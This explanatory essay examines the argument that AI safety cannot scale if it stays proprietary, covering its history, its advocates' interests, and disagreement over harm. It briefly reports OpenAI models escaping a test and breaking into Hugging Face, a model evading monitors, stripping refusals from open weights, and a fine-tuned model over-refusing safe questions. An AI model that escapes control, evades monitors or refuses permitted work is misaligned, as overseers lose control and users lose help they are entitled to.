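# The argument that AI safety cannot scale if it stays proprietary

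## What exactly does the argument claim?

Companies that run AI products try to prevent harm by training models to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, writing rules of use, watching for abuse and closing the accounts of people who break the rules. Together these measures make up a product's safety system. The largest developers keep much of theirs proprietary, which means that outsiders can at most use it through a service and cannot inspect it, change it or run it themselves. Advocates of open-source AI argue that a few companies working in private cannot protect a public as varied as the one that now uses AI, and that other people need to be able to study and adapt the tools, rules and test results. Critics reply that openness also helps attackers.

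The dispute reached a wide audience in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how dozens of companies then campaigned for open models, while safety advocates took the attack as a warning about those models. *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's defenders had turned to an open model after a commercial one refused to help.

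### The post of November 2025

Giada Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face had made the case for openness in a short blog post eight months earlier. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that sorts text according to a written policy its user supplies. OpenAI published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Five days later Pistilli and Kaffee responded with Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025).

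The post begins by welcoming the spread of safety tools from the big laboratories to other developers. It notes, however, that OpenAI had opened the tool but not the policies and examples that guide its own safety systems, so transparency had reached the technical layer but not yet the "normative" one, where someone decides what counts as harm. Its central claim is that, by releasing the model, OpenAI implicitly recognised what the open-source community had said for years, that "safety cannot scale if it remains proprietary". The post argues that private systems cannot reflect the diversity of real risks and values. It also argues that opacity makes protection fragile, because the blind spots of a handful of rule-makers become everyone's, and protections fail in ways users cannot "see, contest, or repair". It ends by listing what is still missing, including open safety benchmarks, shared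 taxonomies of risk, public registries of community-built safeguards, and governance that reaches beyond companies.

Pistilli and Kaffee offer no data for any of this, and their reading of OpenAI's motives favours their own argument. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, did say that safety tools should be available for all to study, modify and reuse. He is quoted in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* by ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety software and helped with the release. But wanting to share tools does not mean admitting that private ones fail, and OpenAI kept relying on an internal counterpart, Safety Reasoner, which its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes as a core part of its safety systems.

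### Four premises

The argument rests on four premises, which the post runs together and which can fail separately:

1. What counts as safe depends on context.
2. A few designers cannot know or represent every context.
3. Secrecy hides the designers' mistakes and stops other people from repairing them.
4. As AI spreads, protection falls behind unless others can adapt it.

The dependence on context is the least controversial of these. Pistilli's post *Preserving Agency* (2025) gives the example of an AI companion that answers every expression of feeling with advice to seek professional help. Someone in crisis may need that response, but someone complaining about a bad day at work will find it dismissive. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) adds that the same output can be harmless in one product and harmful in another, so a model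 lacks much of the information needed to tell which it is. OpenAI agrees, at least about products, and tells developers that they are best placed to understand the risks of what they build.

The claim about a few designers matters more, and it contains two complaints. Designers may not know how people in another country phrase a threat, though research and consultation can narrow that gap. They may also lack the standing to decide for those people what a threat is, which research can't fix. Neither complaint is strictly about secrecy, since a company can consult widely in private and a few volunteers can publish a filter that suits only themselves. The argument therefore holds only if openness brings in more people, and more kinds of people, in practice.

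Pistilli borrows her argument against secrecy from computer security, where the most robust systems stay secure even when everyone knows how they work. She writes that only the small team that built a hidden safeguard can test it. Taken literally, this is too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both invite outsiders to attack their safeguards. Her point about repair still holds, because an outsider who finds a fault in a closed filter can only report it and wait for its developer to fix it.

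The premise about AI's spread depends on who deploys the technology. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) cites Hugging Face's count of generative AI model repositories, which rose from 160,000 in January 2023 to 1.57 million in November 2024. ROOST's *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech* says that many small developers cannot build safety tools from scratch, and that ready-made ones may not suit them or may be unavailable to them. The need for adaptable tools does not by itself rule out proprietary ones, because a company could keep a classifier on its own servers and let each customer write the policy it applies. To rule out that compromise, advocates have to show that dependence on the company is itself a danger.

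### What "scale" means

The word covers at least three kinds of growth, and the premises do not bear equally on all of them.

If scale means more users and more content, closed systems already manage it. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the fragments into which models divide text, and in some launches OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. Openness has no obvious advantage for this kind of scale. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and takes too much computing power to run easily on everything on a platform, and internally it uses smaller classifiers to select the content that needs closer review. The premise about spread applies only when growth comes from new developers without safety staff, rather than from heavier traffic at companies that already have plenty.

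Keeping up with growth in languages and settings is harder for a central team. Designers' gaps in knowledge matter most here, and so does secrecy, because speakers of a badly served language cannot look up how often a closed filter fails them. A central team can still improve its coverage without opening its systems. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports that an update to its hosted moderation model improved accuracy across forty languages. However, François and colleagues say the field is short of multilingual safety benchmarks, the shared tests that would let outsiders check such claims.

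Scale can also mean serving more people who disagree with one another. Better data can teach a classifier to recognise a slur in Yoruba, but it cannot settle whether a discussion forum should allow blasphemy. Here the argument depends on its premises about context and representation, and would even if every classifier worked perfectly. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* page addresses this kind of growth when it recommends open systems for local applications and for models that follow different value systems.

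### One message through a safety system

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller would kill an adult. The person asking might be a nurse, a novelist, a parent who has just found an open packet, or someone in crisis.

Developers build one safeguard into the model during training, by teaching it to decline some requests and answer others. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions that would help someone commit violence, but to discuss violence in factual, historical or educational terms, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Opening this layer means publishing the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware could then change the refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, and make the model stricter, looser or more useful to a hospital. With closed weights, only the developer can change what the model has learned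 to refuse.

A safety classifier, a separate model that labels text or images as allowed or not allowed, also checks the question. A traditional classifier learns what is allowed from thousands of labelled examples, not from the written policy, so a new policy requires new training. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply altogether. An open classifier would come with its weights and, ideally, the policy and examples used to build it. A nursing website could then allow dosage questions while a school blocked them.

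Another classifier checks the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can interrupt an unsafe reply while the model is still producing it. Such a classifier fits a particular model, so publishing it would help few people unless the developer also released the model. Publishing a classifier that reads only finished text would help more people, because it can work with almost any chatbot and whoever runs the chatbot could retune or replace it.

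Monitoring covers more than single exchanges. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and analyses the summaries for large-scale misuse that no single message would reveal. At OpenAI, trained staff review the conversations and accounts that automated systems flag. Monitoring can't be completely open because it relies on other people's private conversations. A company can publish its software, its methods and its criteria for escalating a case, but only whoever holds the records can act on what they contain. For a downloaded model, the person running it holds the records, and the original developer sees nothing.

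Finally, the company can ban the account. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that between July and December 2024 the company banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans. In an open version of this layer, the company would still decide whom to ban, but it would publish its grounds for bans and its ban figures, and offer an appeal that works. Even the company cannot always reverse a block. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, and OpenAI may block an identifier over suspicious biology or chemistry requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide warns that the company cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

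### What a company can open, and what it can keep

Openness therefore gives outsiders control over weights and classifiers, but they can do little more than observe monitoring and bans. Companies also decide separately whether to open each part. Seven of the eight examples below come from OpenAI.

| Part | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | gpt-oss, which anyone may download and alter | GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model that people reach only through a service |
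| Classifiers | gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI's image classifier for child sexual abuse material |
| Policies | OpenAI's teen safety policies | OpenAI's full internal policies |
| Test results | The model card for OpenAI's image classifier | Results for other makers' child-safety classifiers |

Anthropic publishes its Usage Policy but keeps its classifiers closed, so outsiders cannot run the detection and monitoring that enforce it. OpenAI did the reverse in October 2025, when it released a classifier but held back its own policies. In March 2026 it released some ready-made policies in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), covering graphic violence, dangerous challenges and four other risks, but noted that these did not reflect the full extent of its internal rules. Developers may rewrite and translate the teen policies and run the result, whereas people who read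 Anthropic's policy have no way to change how Anthropic applies it.

A developer can publish test results while keeping everything else about a model closed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, whose weights are closed, reports that the model can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI also restricts access to its image classifier, which is free to approved applicants that have a way to review and report what it flags, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). But OpenAI (2026) has published a model card for the classifier, a document that describes how it works and how well. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights the card's finding that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black,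 against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Other makers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether theirs do better.

That is good evidence that secrecy hides mistakes, but weaker evidence for opening the classifier itself, because the test results were enough to expose the gap. Fixing the gap, however, still depends on OpenAI and the organisations that supply its data.

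### Open weights and open-source AI

A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. Open-source AI has to meet a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Volunteers testing the definition found that two research models, Pythia and OLMo, met it and that Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*.

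Developers often fail to distinguish between the two terms. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls the model "an open source model with open weights", though OpenAI released it without the training code and data information that the definition requires. For safety work, this means a developer can run gpt-oss-safeguard, give it a new policy and fine-tune it, but cannot trace a strange judgement back to the training examples that led to it.

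Neither label certifies that a product is safe. The Open Source Initiative deliberately left safety out of its definition, treating it as a separate discussion. Basdevant and colleagues treat safeguards as attributes of a whole system. For example, a company can build a closed chatbot on an open model, and a developer can add an outside moderation filter to a model with little protection of its own.

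Critics of open release reply that the access a clinic needs to adapt a safeguard also lets an attacker study it, or strip the refusals out of a capable model. A company can correct a hosted model or block people who abuse it, but it has almost no way to take back weights that people have downloaded. Perrigo found this worry widespread among safety advocates.

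## Where did the argument come from, and who makes it?

Pistilli and Kaffee wrote in a November 2025 Hugging Face post that the open-source community had voiced their claim "for years", but that is true of only part of it. Programmers have argued since the 1990s that public scrutiny exposes faults a private team misses. The idea that a safety system should also reflect many people's values became a regular part of the case for open AI only around 2023. The demand to open the safety tools themselves is newer still, since most earlier advocates were asking for open models.

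### Scrutiny and software

Eric Raymond, an American programmer, supplied the slogan for the older claim: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He used to believe that the most important software needed a small group of experts who worked in isolation and released nothing before it was ready. He changed his mind because of Linux, an operating system that several thousand part-time volunteers were building over the internet. He then ran a mail program of his own in the same way, and drew the slogan from that experience in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997).

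A longer version of the rule, in Loyola University Chicago's course notes *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*, says that a project needs plenty of co-developers as well as testers. Some of the people who look at the code must therefore be able to fix it. Raymond was also writing about faults that everyone recognises as faults. Extra readers may spot a bug that makes a mail program lose messages, but they can't settle what a filter ought to block.

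Security researchers applied the principle to flaws that attackers could exploit. Details of these flaws used to circulate on closed mailing lists of experts or in academic papers, according to an article from the computing association USENIX (1999). A list called Bugtraq opened the discussion to everyone in 1993, and a backlash followed. Heiser (2001), in *Full Disclosure?*, complained that people used the principle to justify publishing flaws for their own benefit at the expense of everyone else online. Later that year Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and urged researchers to keep the details to themselves.

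The security writer Bruce Schneier took the other side. In *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2001) accused Microsoft of leading the effort to restrict information about vulnerabilities. In *Debating Full Disclosure* he argued that secrecy stops people from judging their own risk, though he granted that publication informs attackers at the same time as everyone else. Researchers usually compromise by giving the software's maker advance notice before they publish. Schneier thinks this works only because makers know that publication will follow. So even the tradition that advocates of open AI invoke allows some delay before publication.

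### Researchers want the models

The dispute reached language models in early 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to release the full version. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended that decision against an earlier article that asked OpenAI to publish the model. OpenAI also kept the weights of GPT-3 private, and in July 2020 Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, an online group that set out to reproduce GPT-3 openly. Stella Biderman, who later became its executive director, told the US Senate that the founders thought the closed release had held back research on the technology's capabilities, limitations and biases.

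EleutherAI's own reasons were public by July 2021, when InfoQ (2021) reported that Leahy had posted a justification on the group's blog. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* makes three points:

- Some safety research, especially on how a model works inside, requires the model itself.
- Withholding a copy achieves little, because OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had already done more than 99% of the damage by showing well-funded groups that the method worked.
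- Limiting access will not protect public debate from machine-written text, since "Security through obscurity is not security."

EleutherAI was confident that models of GPT-3's size were not catastrophically dangerous because GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed. It said that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size. This reasoning does not rely on plural values. It justifies releasing a model only after the world has lived with a similar one for a while, so advocates have to make the case again for each stronger model.

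The BigScience project, which Hugging Face coordinated, added a concern with participation. Its researchers came from many countries, and in 2022 they released BLOOM, a large multilingual model, under a Responsible AI License that lets people download and adapt the model but forbids certain harmful uses. BLOOM is therefore not open source by the Open Source Initiative's standard, which requires a licence to allow use for any purpose. BigScience's researchers were willing to give up some openness for safety, though a licence can't physically stop anyone from misusing a model they have downloaded.

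### Values join the argument

In Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023), Pistilli and her colleagues explicitly connected openness to values, writing that open development lets many people work on AI that "reflects their needs and values". They admitted that openness "faces the tension of less risk control", and they rejected an all-or-nothing view of release. Although Hugging Face champions community control, it keeps a central power to intervene on its own site. According to the newsletter, users can flag a model, and if the community considers it high risk, the company may make it less visible, ask its owner to restrict access or disable it.

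Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the values claim its best-known form in early 2024. He told TIME that people need a variety of AI assistants for the same reason they need a varied press. He explained his reasoning at length a few weeks later in an interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He argued that people will soon get most of their information through AI assistants, and that no assistant can seem unbiased to everyone. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, he said, but if some of the best models are open, any government, company or community can fine-tune one for its own language and outlook. He gave the example of an Indian project to adapt Meta's Llama 2 to the country's 22 official languages.

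The comparison with the press works better for opinions than for dangers. Someone who distrusts one newspaper can read another, but a community that drops its rules on weapons also puts outsiders at risk. LeCun allowed for this in the same interview by proposing a minimum set of guardrails that everybody would agree on, to which each community would add its own. But he expected to build the shared guardrails into a type of AI system that did not yet exist. With the open models available then, anyone able to fine-tune for local values could also remove the shared guardrails.

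### The joint statement of 2023

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Columbia University and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, coordinated an open letter defending openness in AI. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* lists 1,821 signatures. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could prevent society-wide harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They asked for more independent research, more public scrutiny and lower barriers for new companies.

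The letter belongs mainly to the older tradition of scrutiny. Schneier signed it, and it doesn't claim that safety rules should differ between communities. Its signatories also committed to less than the closing slogan suggests, because they acknowledged having "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". Someone who wanted every model published could sign, and so could someone who wanted only better access for auditors. The 1,821 signatures are good evidence that many people rejected secrecy as the only route to safety, but we can infer very little from them about how many favoured releasing the weights of the most capable models.

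### The Columbia Convening

The same organisers then held a series of meetings. The first, in February 2024, was about what openness means for AI models, and the second was about safety. François, Bdeir and Péran (2024) announced the second meeting in *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* as an official event leading up to the French government's AI summit of February 2025.

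Twelve experts prepared for six weeks and wrote a 40-page background document. On 19 November 2024, more than 45 people met in San Francisco to discuss it in five working tracks. They started from the premise that no model is universally "aligned" or "safe", according to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*. The list of participants includes employees of Meta, Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Hugging Face, along with academics, civil-society groups and officials. It lists nobody as an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic.

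François and colleagues published the resulting paper in June 2025. It brings the two traditions together, arguing that openness can improve safety through independent scrutiny, through protections that many people build separately, and through "culturally plural oversight". The paper recommends five directions for research:

- ways for the people whom AI affects to help shape safety systems;
- content filters that keep up with new uses and kinds of media;
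- shared safety infrastructure for the whole field;
- stronger safeguards for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as producing text;
- broader lists of the harms that developers should consider.

These are the conclusions of an invited group working from a shared starting point, and the paper reports no experiment that compares open safety systems with closed ones. Its scope is also narrower than the title, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, implies. François and colleagues concentrated on accidental harm and on deliberate misuse by people with little skill. They included simple jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. They set aside attacks by "motivated, experienced adversaries", including attempts to corrupt a model's training data or plant hidden behaviour in the model. They also left out most measures a developer could take before or during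 a model's main training, and wider effects such as those on work and education.

François and colleagues made this choice because they thought the debate over open models dwelt on malicious people and neglected careless deployment and casual abuse, which cause many of today's problems. The criticism is fair, and it suits a group trying to help ordinary developers. But opponents of open release worry most about skilled attackers, whom the paper excludes, so although it can support the claim that open tools help a small company protect its users, it cannot answer the objection that open models help skilled attackers. The paper does cite the US government's cybersecurity agency, which reported a consensus among security experts that open security tools help defenders more than attackers. That consensus concerns tools for testing and protecting computer systems, and whether it extends to powerful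 AI models is disputed.

### ROOST

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) launched in 2025 to pursue part of this agenda. According to its *Open collaboration in action*, it aims to build open safety tools under community governance. Hugging Face was a founding member, and François, who is listed first on the 2023 statement and the convening paper, became ROOST's founding president.

Yacine Jernite explained Hugging Face's support in *ROOST* on the day of the launch. He wrote that developers tend to treat safety tools as "a guarded competitive advantage rather than a shared good", and that quality suffers when the people who depend on those tools can't see how they work. He added that large companies repeatedly put marginalised people last when left to weigh competing interests alone. Open tools, he argued, would expose those choices to criticism and let developers deal with safety at every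 stage of their work, including preparing training data.

Jernite's post is much closer than EleutherAI's to what Pistilli and Kaffee wrote about nine months later, because it concerns safety tools and combines scrutiny with representation. Jernite and Pistilli both helped write Hugging Face's newsletter, and Jernite also signed the 2023 statement and belonged to the convening's working group. OpenAI later worked with ROOST on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, so by late 2025 support for open safety tools had spread beyond the companies that favour open models. But the argument in its full form came from a fairly small network, and it was about a year old when Pistilli and Kaffee attributed it to the open-source community at large.

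### A separate argument about power

Many of the same people also argue that closed AI gives a few companies too much power. The two arguments often appear together, but either can hold without the other. If a company's private filters worked equally well in every language and satisfied every community, most of the case against proprietary safety would no longer hold, but the company would still control a technology that everyone depended on. And if OpenAI published all its classifiers, policies and test results but kept the weights of its best model private, it would address much of the safety argument while losing little of its power.

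Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the case about power in July 2023. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to proposals that governments license the development of the most capable models. Howard argued that anyone with a complete model can retrain it for any purpose, while the public would get only a restricted service. If AI became extremely powerful, he argued, that gap would make a few companies stronger than states and give criminals a strong reason to steal the weights. He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead. He touched on the safety argument, writing that wider participation would bring more kinds of expertise to bear on threats, but his main concern was who would hold the technology.

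Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, revived both arguments in July 2026. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he wrote, "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction," and pointed out that medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge mistakes. His larger complaint was that a handful of companies decide who may work on the most advanced systems. He proposed a research commons rather than openness at any cost. It would have public and philanthropic money and enough computing power for independent scientists to work on advanced models.

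A month earlier, Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, had accepted the worry about a few companies controlling AI, but they declined to endorse unrestricted release and wanted those companies to keep their most dangerous models closed. They noted that nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on a model once its weights are widely available. They favoured new public-interest institutions that would study advanced models and share what they learn, without always publishing the weights.

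### Who stands to gain

Most prominent advocates have a commercial or institutional interest in openness. That is a reason to rely on their evidence more than their assurances, though it doesn't make them wrong.

| Advocate | Part in the debate | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Publishes the argument and helped to found ROOST | Runs a platform that depends on people sharing models |
| Mozilla | Organised the 2023 statement and the convening | Promotes open technology as its mission and invests in start-ups |
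| Mistral | Its chief executive signed the 2023 statement | Sells AI services and has built its reputation on open models |
| Andrew Ng | Signed the 2023 statement | Runs AI Fund, whose start-ups can build on free models |
| Andy Konwinski | Calls for an open research commons | Co-founded Databricks, which sells companies tools for building AI |
| Nvidia | Takes part in open-model projects | Sells chips to those who train or run models |

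Nvidia's interest is about to grow, because it is buying Hugging Face. TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) reports that news of the planned purchase in August 2026 raised doubts about whether the platform could stay neutral. Nvidia confirmed the purchase on 3 September, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) reports that by late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. The sale had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, and that Hugging Face would remain independent and would not favour Nvidia's chips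 over competitors'.

The deal complicates the argument because, if most open models and safeguards reach the public through one platform, its owner decides what to host and on what terms. People who have already downloaded a safeguard could keep using it, which is an advantage over a hosted service, but they would still depend on a platform owned by Nvidia to find new ones and share their own.

Meta's record shows how quickly a company's support for openness can change. LeCun argued in 2024 that releasing models did not hurt Meta, because the company made its money from advertising and business customers. Its motives drew suspicion even then. After Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, in which more than 50 organisations promote open AI, Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* pointed out that Meta was less open about how it treated content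 moderators and used people's photographs as training data.

LeCun said in a 2026 interview that Meta's leaders had debated every week whether to release Llama 2, until Mark Zuckerberg decided in favour. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, which covered the interview, adds that Meta has since "clammed up" and that Chinese laboratories now lead in open models. LeCun has left Meta and started his own company. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a speech in which LeCun promotes Project Tapestry, a plan for many countries to train a shared model without handing over their data. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and IBM are taking part. LeCun also said that he had tried to interest Meta's leadership in the idea, but that it "didn't quite fly".

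The developers of closed models have at least as much at stake. They sell access to their systems, so a free model of similar quality threatens their income, and a law against releasing such models would remove a competitor. Asawa and Gonzalez accept that these companies may sincerely fear misuse and know more than anyone about what the newest models can do. Because of that knowledge, lawmakers rely on advice from the companies that stricter rules might protect. LeCun goes further and accuses Anthropic of lobbying to make open source effectively illegal, but French Tech Journal reports no evidence for the charge, and LeCun now runs a rival AI company.

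## Can one set of safety rules fit people who disagree about harm?

In her September 2025 post, *Preserving Agency*, Pistilli describes an AI companion that refuses all emotional talk as paternalistic, because it restricts people for their own good without asking them. Its designers want to prevent unhealthy dependence, but she warns that people who keep meeting unexplained refusals may conclude that the system doesn't trust their judgment. She would prefer the companion to explain that it processes patterns in language and doesn't truly understand emotions, then offer to keep talking, so that users can decide what kind of help they want.

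That may well be a better design, but Pistilli gives no figures on how many users find refusals dismissive or how many become dependent. Tech Policy Press's *As AI Companions Reshape Teen Life, Neurodivergent Youth Deserve a Voice* raises the same concern, that debates about which topics to block slide into paternalism. It also warns that a chatbot shapes its user's behaviour over long conversations, and that guardrails may fail after hundreds of messages. An honest explanation in the first message might have little effect by then.

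OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 showed how hard it is to please everyone with one setting. The new model had a more muted tone than its predecessor, and a backlash led OpenAI to partially restore the old model within 24 hours, according to NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?*. Santa Clara University's *The flip side of interacting for too long with a chatbot* reports that some users grieved for what they called their only friend, while others had found the old model's flattery annoying. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised a warmer personality that would be less annoying "to most users". Someone worried about dependence might see the cooler tone as a safeguard, but users attached to the old model experienced it as a loss.

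### The same post on two websites

Two sites can agree completely about what is harmful and still need different rules, because the same mistake can do more damage to one site than to the other. A filter makes a false positive when it removes a harmless post, and a false negative when it leaves up a harmful one. Let c_FP and c_FN be the damage each of these mistakes does to a site, and let p be the probability that a particular post is harmful.

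Removing the post is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p) × c_FP. The expected cost of leaving it up is p × c_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which works out as:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Members of a forum for bereaved people write about death all the time, and deleting an innocent message about a parent's last days would be cruel. The forum might therefore treat a false positive as four times as bad as a false negative, and remove a post only if the estimated probability that it is harmful is above 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. In a children's game, deleting a harmless message does little damage, but showing a child something disturbing does a lot. If the game treats a false negative as nine times as bad as a false positive, it should remove any message with a probability above 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1.

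Now suppose that both sites receive a post with a 0.3 probability of being harmful.

| Site | Expected cost if removed | Expected cost if left up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement forum | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | Leave it up |
| Children's game | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | Remove it |

A common rule has to be wrong for one of the sites. If it removes the post, the forum suffers an avoidable loss of 2.5, and if it leaves the post up, the game suffers an avoidable loss of 2. Moving the threshold only changes which site suffers. At 0.5, the game shows children every post between 0.1 and 0.5, and the forum has to remove every post between 0.5 and 0.8. If we assume the two sites' losses are comparable and add them, the best common threshold is one third. The post then stays up, with a total loss of 3, compared with 1 if each site follows its own rule.

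The numbers are invented, but whenever two sites weigh the mistakes differently, some posts will fall between their thresholds. A more accurate filter reduces the problem because it gives more posts a probability close to 0 or 1, where both sites would make the same decision. A perfect filter would eliminate it if both sites meant the same thing by "harmful".

### How far people differ

One set of safety rules often doesn't fit people who disagree about harm. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues studied 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups to judge every conversation, then excluded 19 for poor work. That left 104 judgments on each conversation, whereas most datasets of this type have three to five. A judgment counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to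 any of 16 questions about topics such as harm, bias and misinformation. Just over 60% of the judgments were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure".

In-house safety experts judged the same conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when most raters thought them safe, while the reverse was true of only 4%. The experts may have noticed real problems that the public missed, since their job includes writing the guidelines for raters. Still, a company that relied on these experts alone would block many conversations that most of these raters accepted. Aroyo and colleagues caution that some disagreement comes from mistakes or badly designed questions, so the figures overstate differences in values by an unknown amount.

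For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models, often about their values or a controversial subject, and to rate the replies. In a survey beforehand, most participants agreed that it was important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The importance of a model's alignment with values averaged only 54, and the answers varied widely. People therefore disagree about how much weight a model should give to values, as well as which values it should have.

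In the representative American sample, even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they compared it with up to three others. This is limited evidence that their values differ, because picking one of four at random would give 25%, and several good models would split the vote even among people who shared the same values. Kirk and colleagues also found that preferences differed among people who had asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, which is stronger evidence of disagreement. Those preferences covered style and usefulness as well as safety. However, the sample may understate how much people differ worldwide, because all the participants spoke English and most were white, Western and educated.

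### Refusing part of a topic

People who disagree about a subject seldom want to ban all of it. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) describe a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant that use the same model. Both need to answer factual questions about an election, but they may need different limits on political persuasion. Standard filters often have no category for such limits. The elections category in Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, covers false information about how elections work but not manipulation.

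The researchers, who work at the company Multiverse Computing, tried to teach a narrower rule to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They first trained it on examples of refusals to manipulative political requests. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from about 9% to 85%. The training was meant to restrict only these requests, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on a standard set of safe questions that merely sound dangerous, from 2% to 74%.

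Paired examples worked better. In a separate comparison, the researchers added harmless requests that closely resembled the manipulative ones, along with helpful answers. When tested on new pairs, the model wrongly refused 4% of the harmless requests, down from 33%. It also caught slightly fewer manipulative requests, 88% instead of 92%. A developer can thus train a model to refuse some requests on a topic and answer others, though the model will make some mistakes of both kinds. The evidence covers only political persuasion and comes mostly from one model.

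López-Ávila and colleagues call the boundary between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth". They conclude that whoever chooses it should be transparent and accountable. Qwen3-8B's open weights let them run the experiment themselves, but a closed developer could do the same training for a customer.

### What an average hides

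Developers usually need one label for each example, so they combine people's judgments by averaging them or taking a majority vote. Suppose users rate two posts from 0 (harmless) to 10 (seriously harmful), and a site removes any post that averages 5 or more. One post is a joke about a small ethnic group (group C), and the other contains mild swearing.

| Group | Share of users | Rating of the joke | Rating of the swearing |
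|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 30% | 2 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 8 | 2 |
| Average | | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The site treats the posts as equally harmless, although the people the joke is about consider it seriously harmful. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not help. Even if the site gave each group equal weight, the joke would score only about 3.7 and stay up. The site could instead remove anything that any group rates at 5 or more, but then a group offended by criticism of its religion could suppress that criticism for everyone. Any method of combining the ratings involves a choice about whose judgment counts, and an average makes that choice harder to see.

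Kirk and colleagues found a similar effect in their data. They simulated what would happen if a panel of 100 Americans chose one model for the whole country. When they drew all 100 from the white participants, the average result for the population was better than with a representative panel, but non-white people were worse off. A developer that looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white panel.

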